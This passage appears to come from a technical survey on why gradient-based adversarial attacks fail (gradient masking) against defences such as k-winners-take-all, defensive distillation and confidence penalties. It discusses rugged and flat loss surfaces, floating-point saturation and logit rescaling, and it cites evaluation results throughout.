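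Suppose a layer outputs 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00, $k$ is 2, and the next layer adds the first two outputs and subtracts the third. The result is 5.01. If a tiny change to the image turns the last two outputs into 2.00 and 2.01, the function drops the second output and keeps the third, and the result falls to 0.99. With ReLU, the result would have fallen from 3.01 to 2.99.

As long as the same outputs survive in every layer, the logits are a linear function of the image and have an ordinary gradient. When the surviving set changes, the logits jump to a different linear function. The Taylor expansion can't describe such a jump, and the gradient on one side contains no information about it. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a layer with random weights the jumps become denser as the layer gets wider, so that ever smaller changes to the image are enough to cause one. (Rescaling the whole image is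 an exception, since it leaves the order of the outputs unchanged.)

They also explained why such a network can still learn even though its loss is jagged over inputs. A sufficiently wide layer keeps almost entirely different sets of outputs for different training images, so adjusting the weights for one image rarely disturbs the others, and the loss changes largely smoothly with the weights.

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031, about 8/255. With ordinary training, the most damaging of several attacks left a ReLU network with 0% robust accuracy and a k-winners-take-all network with 13.1%. With adversarial training, the figures were 43.6% and 50.7%. Adversarial examples made on other networks worked less well than gradient attacks, which seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

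*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that improve its objective.

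They ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB didn't fool the network on any image. The two versions of PGD lowered its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. With 10,000 queries instead of 5,000, and ten restarts instead of a single run, Square Attack lowered the accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

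That order is unusual. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left 53.10% and the better version of PGD left 44.28%. The k-winners-take-all network was the only CIFAR-10 network in the evaluation on which Square Attack beat every gradient attack. (On MNIST, Square Attack won on eight of nine networks, but by at most 5.6 points, compared with 11.9 here.)

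Changing the surrogate loss made little difference. With five restarts, the self-adjusting version of PGD left accuracy at 32.4% with cross-entropy and 32.1% with the margin loss. Larger steps helped slightly, as in the ripple example. Ordinary PGD left accuracy at 36.0% with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ and 34.2% with steps of $2\varepsilon$, which are long enough to cross the whole ball. Croce and Hein found that such long steps did worse on most other networks. They suggest that where long steps do better, PGD is working as an "informed random search".

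Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined the loss surface in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. When they changed the input by up to 0.1% along a random direction, the logit gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new value, and stayed constant again. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

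At each of 100 steps, they then estimated the average slope around the current point from 20,000 random perturbations and followed it, which takes about two million perturbed inputs per image. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained k-winners-take-all network fell to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one to 0.16%. The attack still used cross-entropy, so the surrogate loss can't have been why PGD failed. This is the cleanest evidence for the rugged-surface account, because the experiment changed only the search.

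The result for the adversarially trained network also shows how ruggedness can harm training. Its robust accuracy was 0.16%, while a comparable ReLU network had 43.6% under Xiao and colleagues' attacks. Tramèr and colleagues explain that if the attack used in training doesn't reliably find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them. They also point out that adversarial examples made on other networks are often weak, even when both networks have the same architecture, so the failure of such examples proved little.

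### "Ensemble everything everywhere", a surface made spiky by noise

Few designers make a network discontinuous deliberately, so the account also needs cases where ruggedness was a side effect. Logit pairing, a training method that pulls the logits of different images together, is one such case, with bumpy loss surfaces. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" is another. It combines three steps:

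- It makes copies of the image at several resolutions and adds random noise to them, along with random shifts in position, contrast and colour.
- It attaches a small classifier to several layers of the network, so that each of these layers produces its own logits.
- It combines these logits with a function called CrossMax, which normalises them and then takes, for each class, the third-highest score across the layers.

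Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss surface for this defence and found it covered in spikes. When they fixed the random choices so that every evaluation used the same noise, the surface became much smoother, though it still had a large dip. When they instead averaged the loss over many random draws, the surface had a stable overall shape with small spikes. Most of the original spikes were therefore sampling noise, and the attack had been comparing losses computed with different noise at each point. In k-winners-take-all, by contrast, the jumps stay in the same place however often one evaluates the network.

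They also ran a test with a known answer. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, then applied the attack from the defence's original evaluation. The attack found one only 60% of the time, although this was on a modified network.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages, on 100 test images per dataset with $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

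| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD run on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, other step counts and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

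The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. Averaging over random draws, the remedy for the spikes, lowered accuracy by only 5 points when first added. However, each of PGD's 500 steps used fresh noise, so the attack had already done some averaging. CrossMax may also make the surface rugged in its own way. A small change to the image can change which layer supplies a class's score, and the slope then changes abruptly even though the score doesn't jump.

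The loss values are more direct evidence that the search failed. Images made on the copy without CrossMax reached a higher average loss on the real defence than images made by attacking the real defence directly. The direct attack had therefore missed higher losses within the same perturbation balls. The second attack used cross-entropy throughout and still lowered accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, so the change of surrogate loss in the last stage of the PGD attack wasn't essential.

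These figures correct an error in the first version of the evaluation, in which each round of the attack measured its perturbation from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error and found that it allowed changes of up to 160/255. Fort, who had helped design the defence, reported a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of it under attacks that kept to the limit. That figure doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because the two come from different models and attacks. Both are upper bounds on true robust accuracy and are far below the 47.9% measured under AutoAttack.

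The defence had looked convincing partly because its gradients seemed meaningful. An attack that started from a blank image, with no limit on how much it could change the image, produced pictures that resembled the target class. The ripple example suggests how this can happen on a rugged surface. The trend outweighs the ripple over a long path, but inside a small ball the ripple may determine the attack's direction.

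### Scattered gradients over weights and unsteady gradients over inputs

Adversarial training produces a kind of ruggedness too, but over the weights. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied the worst-case loss $L_\varepsilon(\theta)$, which is the highest loss in each training image's ball, averaged over the images, for a network with weights $\theta$. They assumed that the ordinary loss is smooth, so that its gradient over the weights changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ per unit change in the weights and $L_{\theta x}$ per unit change in the input. For two sets of weights, they then proved that

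$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The last term doesn't shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case input from one side of the ball to the other, a distance of up to $2\varepsilon$, and the gradient then changes abruptly. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

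They illustrate it with one weight $\theta$, an input of 1 and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the worst-case input is 0.4 when $\theta$ is negative and 1.6 when it is positive. The slope of the worst-case loss with respect to $\theta$ therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at $\theta = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1.

Liu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that training with a larger $\varepsilon$ led to sharper minima over the weights. When they moved the weights slightly in opposite ways along the most sharply curved direction, PGD produced much less similar perturbations for the two resulting networks. The perturbations stayed similar when they moved the weights along a random direction.

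This does not mean that the loss surface an attacker climbs is rugged. Gradient scattering makes training harder, but an attacker works with fixed weights. Adversarial training also tends to smooth the loss over inputs. The loss surfaces over weights and over inputs are still connected in one way, because if a tiny change in the weights moves the worst-case input across the ball, the ball must already contain distant points with almost the same high loss.

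Durgule (2026) argues in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that unsteady input gradients aren't enough to show masking either. Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and compared the gradient's direction at successive PGD steps using cosine similarity, where 1 means the direction stayed the same and 0 means the two directions were unrelated. Early in the attack, the similarity averaged 0.758 for a network adversarially trained with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.198 for one trained with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Yet under PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the second network had 68.24% robust accuracy, compared with 8.35% for the first.

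Durgule takes this to mean that a robust network doesn't need steady gradients. That is plausible, since training with a larger $\varepsilon$ should give more robustness at that $\varepsilon$. But the only test of robustness was PGD with 20 steps and three restarts, and a network that isn't robust would give the same result if its unsteady gradients made PGD fail. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, would help distinguish the two cases. The same question applies to the classifiers that Zou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, whose gradients also have unstable directions.

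### Similar losses from 100,000 starting points

The main evidence against the rugged-surface account comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD 100,000 times per image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers on either ordinary or adversarially trained networks. In the one-dimensional ripple example, runs with short steps end anywhere from 0.87 below the clean loss to 1.01 above it. If small peaks were stopping PGD on real networks, one might expect a similar spread.

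The maxima were clearly distinct. They were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. So the surfaces had many local maxima, as the account requires, but the loss was nearly the same whichever one a run reached.

Similar losses across PGD runs don't by themselves show that the runs came close to the highest loss, because averaging over many pixels can also make the losses similar. Suppose the loss is the average of 3,072 copies of the ripple function, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image. Some pixel values would get stuck low and others high, and the differences would largely cancel. Nearly all runs with short steps would end about 0.10 above the clean loss, and few if any of 100,000 would end more than 0.15 above it, even though the highest loss in the ball would be 1.01 above it.

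Another of their measurements makes this explanation less likely for the networks they studied. In the many-pixel ripple example, a point halfway between two maxima has, on average, about the same loss as a random point, because each run has climbed only nearby ripples. On the real networks, the loss dipped between maxima, but along the whole line it stayed considerably higher than at a random point, so the runs had apparently climbed the same broad rise.

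The experiment can't exclude a narrow peak with a much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If the starting points that lead to such a peak make up a millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time. Their conjecture that no other gradient attack would do much better concerns only what such attacks can find, so an image with an adversarial example on a narrow peak would still count as robust under all of them.

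Croce and Hein later found somewhat higher losses on the same group's adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. PGD with a fixed step size levelled off at a lower loss, whatever step size they chose. The higher losses led to few additional misclassifications. With cross-entropy and five restarts, switching from PGD with momentum and steps of $\varepsilon/4$ to the self-adjusting version lowered robust accuracy from 44.8% to 44.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.3% to 89.4% on MNIST. On the k-winners-take-all network, the same change lowered it from 36.0% to 32.4%, and Square Attack then found many more adversarial examples.

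## Flat surfaces and over-confident outputs, where the gradient vanishes

On a flat surface, the gradient may point the right way but be too small for the computer to represent, unlike on a rugged surface, where it is often large but misleading. The usual cause of flatness is an over-confident output. The confidence and surface-shape explanations therefore overlap, because a network's confidence partly determines the shape of its input loss surface.

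### The gradient of cross-entropy

The cross-entropy loss for an input with true class $y$ is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its gradient with respect to the input is $-\nabla z_y + \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, $\nabla z_y$ equals $\sum_j p_j \nabla z_y$. Substituting this makes the term for the true class cancel:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

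The loss gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes. Each wrong class contributes the gradient of its logit minus the true class's logit, weighted by the probability the network gives that wrong class. The weights add up to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. If a network is 99% confident in the right class, its loss is therefore at most a hundredth as steep as the steepest of these logit differences.

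Suppose the logit gap is 20 and only one wrong class matters. That class has a probability of about $e^{-20}$, or $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 differs from 1 by about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the computer rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_y$ is $p_y - 1$, which is then computed as zero.

When the true class's probability rounds to 1, the wrong class's probability stays nonzero, because 32-bit arithmetic is much finer near 0 than near 1. The attack therefore follows $\nabla z_i$ instead of $\nabla(z_i - z_y)$, so it still finds changes that raise the wrong class's logit but misses those that only lower the true class's logit. PGD's sign step can handle a tiny gradient, but it can't restore the missing $-\nabla z_y$ term.

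At larger gaps the gradient becomes exactly zero. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, which corresponds to a gap of about 87. Smaller numbers lose precision, and they round to zero once the gap exceeds about 103. Some systems set all of these smaller numbers to zero.

### Changing confidence without changing any label

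Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant $c$ leaves the largest logit the largest on every input. No label changes, and every adversarial example remains one. (Dividing the logits by a "temperature" $T$ is the same operation, with $c = 1/T$.) The gradient does change, to

$$c \sum_{i \ne y} p_i^{(c)} \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

where $p_i^{(c)}$ is the probability computed from the multiplied logits. For the earlier cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, the weights on the two wrong classes are:

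| Multiplier $c$ | Confidence in "cat" | Weight on dog | Weight on bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.00000002 |
| 100 | 1 (rounded) | about $4 \times 10^{-42}$ | 0 (rounded) |

The gradient shrinks at both ends of the table, but its direction changes differently at each end. With $c = 0.01$, dog and bird count equally, so the attack pushes both logits up at once, which can lead to a spread-out but correct output. With $c = 10$, dog counts about 22,000 times as much as bird, so the attack moves almost directly towards dog, the nearest rival. High confidence therefore prevents the failure described in the low-confidence account, until the gradient values become too small to compute with.

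Confidence alone therefore can't determine whether an adversarial example exists. Two networks that differ only in $c$ are equally robust, so if PGD measures different robust accuracies for them, the higher figure is an overestimate.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network from a defence called neural level sets. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy found few adversarial examples. Dividing the logits by factors of up to 1,000 restored the gradient, and PGD then found many more. The margin loss is less sensitive to scale because it contains no exponentials, but they point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

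### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of vanishing gradients began as a defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a network on another network's probabilities instead of on plain labels:

1. Train a first network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, for example 100.
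2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at temperature $T$.
4. Classify new images with the second network at a temperature of 1.

High temperatures make the recorded probabilities nearly even. On CIFAR-10, the average highest probability was 0.72 at $T = 1$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$, close to the 0.10 that an even spread over ten classes would give.

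Papernot and colleagues tested the defence against an attack that aims for a chosen wrong class by making large changes to at most 112 pixel values. At $T = 100$, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also reduced the gradients the attack uses by factors of up to $10^{30}$.

Papernot and colleagues argued that defensive distillation works by making the network smoother. If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, and they expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. They acknowledged that this step needed further analysis. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

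But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the second network learned to compensate for the division by producing larger logits. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. At a temperature of 1, softmax turned these large logits into probabilities of almost exactly 0 and 1. Increasing a logit gap by 69 can shrink the gradient by a factor of $10^{30}$, so saturation can explain the reduction even if the logits aren't smooth.

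Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack to divide the logits by $T$ before applying softmax. With two smaller changes, it produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images against a distilled network, altering 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and altered 45 pixels. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it shows no sign that distillation helped.

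Their longer follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), examined why each older attack had failed. Some stalled because the gradient rounded to zero, and the paper reports that dividing the logits by $T$ fixed this for one of them. Another attack used the logits directly, which don't saturate, but failed because it gave all the non-target classes equal weight. It would reject a pixel that raised the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15. Distillation made such irrelevant differences larger. This is the same equal weighting as in the first row of the table above, but in an extremely confident network.

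FGSM also failed at first because of zero gradients, but it kept failing after the division by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. One possible reason is that FGSM takes only a single step, while the loss surface curves between the input and the edge of the ball. Carlini and Wagner's own new attacks succeeded on every image they tried, under all three measures of perturbation size.

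### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Defensive distillation raises a model's confidence as a side effect. An easy task can also raise confidence, as it did in the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues studied.

The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. With a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and empty bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. With a three-layer network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but none of the empty ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

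They traced the zeros by hand for two similar images. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8. The wrong class's probability should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the computer returned zero, and a zero at the last layer makes the gradient zero in every earlier layer. The other image had a gap of 36.6, a wrong-class probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, and a nonzero gradient.

Mahmood and colleagues then used the self-adjusting version of PGD to compare two loss functions, cross-entropy and a difference of logits. The table gives robust accuracy for two ResNet-20 networks, one trained on images that included marginal marks, which are hard to classify, and the other trained only on clear cases.

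| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Marginal marks, cross-entropy | Marginal marks, logits | Clear cases, cross-entropy | Clear cases, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 64.5% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results show clear signs of gradient masking. On the first network, robust accuracy rises with $\varepsilon$. On the second, the attack never succeeds, even at $\varepsilon = 255/255$, where it can change the image without limit.

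In all of these failures, the arithmetic made the gradient of the surrogate loss, cross-entropy, useless. Low confidence can't explain any of them, because with only two classes, a perfect search on cross-entropy would have found an adversarial example wherever one existed.

These attacks suggest that the clear-case network also had real robustness. At 8/255, attacks using the difference of logits also failed on every image, even though this loss avoids the rounding problem. An input with a zero gradient can therefore be either robust or vulnerable.

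### Text classifiers that are too confident or not confident enough

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the temperature argument experimentally. They made two more versions of a language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative by rescaling its logits. Average confidence was 97.08% for the original, 99.98% for the over-confident version and 50.00007% for the under-confident one. All three assign the same label to every text.

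The attacks replace words or characters instead of following a gradient over pixels, but they still rely on how the model's output responds to each change. The table shows accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces whole words. For the last two columns, Raina and colleagues rescaled the logits again to find adversarial texts, then ran those texts on the version under attack.

| Version | Attacked directly | Rescaled to fit clean data | Rescaled to help the attack |
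|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.42% | – | – |
| Over-confident | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
| Under-confident | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |

Both the over-confident and under-confident versions appeared more robust than the original, the over-confident one by far the most. Ordinary calibration, which chooses the temperature that gives the lowest loss on clean, labelled texts, removed this effect for the over-confident version. It didn't help against the under-confident version, perhaps because its optimiser had difficulty finding a suitable temperature. Searching directly for the temperature at which a different attack did the most damage reduced that version's apparent robustness to the original's level too.

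The under-confident result doesn't support the low-confidence account, because the task has only two classes and probability can't spread over several wrong ones. The more likely cause is again a lack of usable differences in the output. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. If the model's outputs had this precision, only about a dozen distinct values lay between an even split and its average confidence, so many word changes would have had no visible effect.

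Over-confidence can also arise by accident. Some adversarial training methods normalise the gradient during training, and Raina and colleagues found that this step alone made models almost completely confident. Adding the normalisation to ordinary training raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 20.42% to 53.03%, but calibration brought accuracy back down to 21.36%. They recommend adjusting the temperature in every test of robustness.

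One gain remained after calibration. When they trained with a temperature of 200, which resembles defensive distillation without the first network, accuracy under PWWS was 31.49% instead of 21.36%. They suggest that high-temperature training pushes the logits of different classes further apart, but leave a rigorous explanation to future work. This gain of about 10 points, compared with an apparent gain of over 30 from saturation, gives a sense of how much an uncalibrated test can overstate robustness.

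### Attacks that rescale the logits at every step

A fixed temperature suits some inputs better than others. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, describe two losses that adjust the scale for each input and each step. Both compute cross-entropy on the logits

$$\frac{t\,z}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the current gap between the two largest logits, treated as a constant when taking the gradient. After this division, the gap between the top two classes is always $t$. The older loss, MIFPE (short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), dates from 2023 and sets $t = 1$. The newer one, T-MIFPE, recalculates $t$ at every step.

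To choose $t$, Yu and colleagues assume a worst-case rounding error of fixed size, $2^{-23}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The relative error is then smallest where the weight on the useful direction is largest. While the label is still correct, that weight is

$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_{\text{top}})$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the rescaled probability of the top class. If $t$ is tiny, the first factor makes the weight small, and if $t$ is large, the second does. With two classes the best value is about 1.28, which gives the top class a probability of 0.78. Setting $t = 1$ produces a weight only 3% smaller, so the two losses should behave much alike in that case.

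In tests with 100 steps of PGD, MIFPE and T-MIFPE improved most over cross-entropy on the neural level sets network that Croce and Hein had rescaled. The network's robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.15% with MIFPE and 40.12% with T-MIFPE. The margin loss lowered it to 40.07%, and AutoAttack, with at least 4,900 steps, lowered it to 39.77%. On every other network, accuracy with T-MIFPE was less than 4 percentage points below accuracy with cross-entropy.

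Yu and colleagues also attribute the smaller improvements to floating-point error, but that is hard to reconcile with their error formula. At a confidence of 0.9, a rounding error of $2^{-23}$ is about a millionth of the weight $1 - p_y$. Most of the networks they tested were adversarially trained, which tends to lower confidence, so rounding should rarely have mattered.

The low-confidence account explains these networks better. If the top two logits differ by 0.2, MIFPE multiplies all the logits by 5, which shifts weight away from distant wrong classes and towards the nearest one. The same formula can therefore correct two failures, by lowering the confidence of saturated outputs and by sharpening outputs that are spread out. An evaluator can't tell which of the two an improvement under T-MIFPE comes from without also recording the confidence before rescaling.

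### When a flat surface is a safe one

The loss surface is flat wherever every product $p_i \nabla(z_i - z_y)$ is small. A small $\nabla(z_i - z_y)$ throughout the ball is better evidence of robustness than a small $p_i$, which may only reflect saturation. Within an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the gap $z_y - z_i$ can shrink by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient in the ball. If the gap at the clean input exceeds this bound for every wrong class, the ball contains no adversarial example. Rescaling the logits changes the confidence but not the ratio of the gap to its gradient norm, so this ratio is informative when confidence isn't.

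Much research on flatness concerns the loss as a function of the weights rather than the input. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) connected the two in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They split a network into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers $\phi$, and a last layer, which multiplies $\phi$ by weights $w$ to produce logits. Because of this multiplication, a change in the features has the same effect as a suitable change in the weights. Flatness over the last layer's weights therefore limits how fast the loss can change as the features change.

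They measured the opposite of flatness, relative sharpness, and derived a simple formula for it under cross-entropy:

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \, \|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j (1 - p_j)$$

The sum measures how uncertain the output is. It is 0.9 when the probability is spread evenly over ten classes and 0.02 when one of two classes has a probability of 0.99. It falls to zero when the output is fully confident, whether right or wrong. In networks with piecewise linear logits, the curvature of the loss over the inputs within each piece depends on the probabilities in the same way, so the loss surface over the inputs is also flat when the output is saturated.

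Suppose the features change by at most $\Lambda$ times any change in the input and always have a length of at least $r$. For a network whose weights are at a minimum of the loss, Walter and colleagues proved a bound of the form

$$L(x') - L(x) \le \frac{\Lambda^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa\,\delta^2 + C\,\delta^3$$

for any input $x'$ within an $\ell_2$ distance $\delta$ of $x$. The constant $C$ depends on $\Lambda$, $r$, the number of classes and the number of features. A flatter network has a smaller first term, so the loss stays low over a larger distance. The second term remains even when $\kappa$ is zero, which means that the guaranteed distance levels off however flat the network becomes. They don't present the bound as tight enough for practical guarantees.

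By the temperature argument, the bound can also hold only for last-layer weights of limited size, because $C$ doesn't include their size. Multiplying those weights by a large $s$ makes the clean output more confident and drives $\kappa$ towards zero. But if there is an adversarial example at distance $\delta$, its loss grows at least in proportion to $s$ and eventually exceeds any fixed $C\delta^3$.

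Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights in a CIFAR-10 network by factors from 0.25 to 50, which is the same as multiplying the logits if bias terms are ignored. They then tracked the loss along the paths of a weak PGD attack. In their example, the loss rose steadily from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it hardly changed for most of the path and then rose abruptly. The larger factor made the flat region wider and flatter without moving the decision boundary.

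### Flat regions on the wrong side of the boundary

Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness during a stronger attack, ten steps of PGD with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Sharpness rose quickly to a peak and then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. They interpret the peak as the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Beyond it, the attack entered a broad, flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley". Ma and colleagues likewise found low output entropy after successful PGD attacks on networks without adversarial training.

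The gradient at the end of an attack can be close to zero either because the attack never left a confident, correct region or because it has already crossed into a confident, wrong one. An evaluator who looks only at the gradient could therefore mistake a success for a failure. Checking the predicted label distinguishes the two cases, whereas measuring how flat the loss is over the weights, a property some training methods aim for, does not.

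It also matters which directions the surface is flat in. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images. Training on the enlarged images raised clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%, but PGD reduced accuracy to zero. When they reset the inserted pixels to their original values after the attack, accuracy returned to 88.11%. The attack had evidently relied on the inserted pixels, which never varied in training, so training had not discouraged steep slopes in those directions.

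The attack didn't take the reset into account, so that recovery isn't evidence of robustness in the original pixels. An attack restricted to those pixels might have done far more damage. The experiment also can't show much loss of robustness, because PGD had already reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.07%.

*Uncanny Valley* examples lie on flat parts of the loss surface, but some adversarial examples do not. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated examples that exploit patterns shared by many networks from "adversarial bugs", which are peculiar to one network. They trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights. If an attack on the original network hardly changed the average output of the other four, they counted the resulting example as a bug.

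Bugs were common only under weak attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Crawford and colleagues classed 51.4% of successful examples at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ as bugs by one of their thresholds, compared with 0.1% at 8/255. When they plotted the loss for the attack's target class around sample images, the bugs lay in much sharper minima than the other adversarial examples. Bugs also tended to be fragile. The random crops, flips and colour changes used in training restored the original label about 86% of the time for examples built specifically not to fool other networks.

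These results are compatible with the Uncanny Valley, because Walter and colleagues used perturbations of size 8/255, at which bugs had almost disappeared. A small perturbation may only just push an input into an irregular pocket of the wrong class, while a larger one can push it deep into a region that many networks would also mislabel.

Crawford and colleagues then trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even when they change slightly. At 1/255, robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful examples that were bugs fell from 51.4% to 9.2%. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 0.7% after ordinary training. The average perturbation needed to exploit the shared patterns was 0.013 per pixel after ordinary or sharpness-aware training, but 0.051 after adversarial training.

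## Does training a model to be less confident make it robust?

Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than ordinary networks and harder to attack. Several defences penalise confidence to try to make networks harder to attack, because the penalty adds almost no computation, while adversarial training requires a full attack on every batch. Networks trained with a confidence penalty do resist short PGD attacks, but they may not be robust. Low-confidence outputs or the shape of the loss surface could make PGD fail even though adversarial examples remain.

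### Four ways to lower confidence

Label smoothing changes the labels used in training. An ordinary label gives the true class a probability of 1. A smoothed label gives it a lower target $t$ and splits the rest evenly among the other $K-1$ classes. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the output matches these targets, which happens at a logit gap of

$$\ln\frac{t\,(K-1)}{1-t}$$

With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. With label smoothing, ten classes and a target of 0.25 for the correct class, the loss is lowest when the gap is only $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with that target and found that its logits spanned a range of about 1.2, compared with about 20 without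 smoothing.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) proved in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that label smoothing is the same as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty. The penalty is $1-t$ times the difference between the true class's logit and the average of the other logits.

The other three methods come from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Each adds a penalty to the training loss.

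- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.
- Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes.
- Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits themselves.

Kannan and colleagues included clean logit pairing only to measure how much the pairing penalty contributed by itself. To their surprise, it produced high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They guessed that the penalty worked by making the logits smaller, and tried logit squeezing to test this.

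Adversarial logit pairing also squeezes logits. If $z$ and $z'$ are the logits of the clean and adversarial images, the penalty expands to

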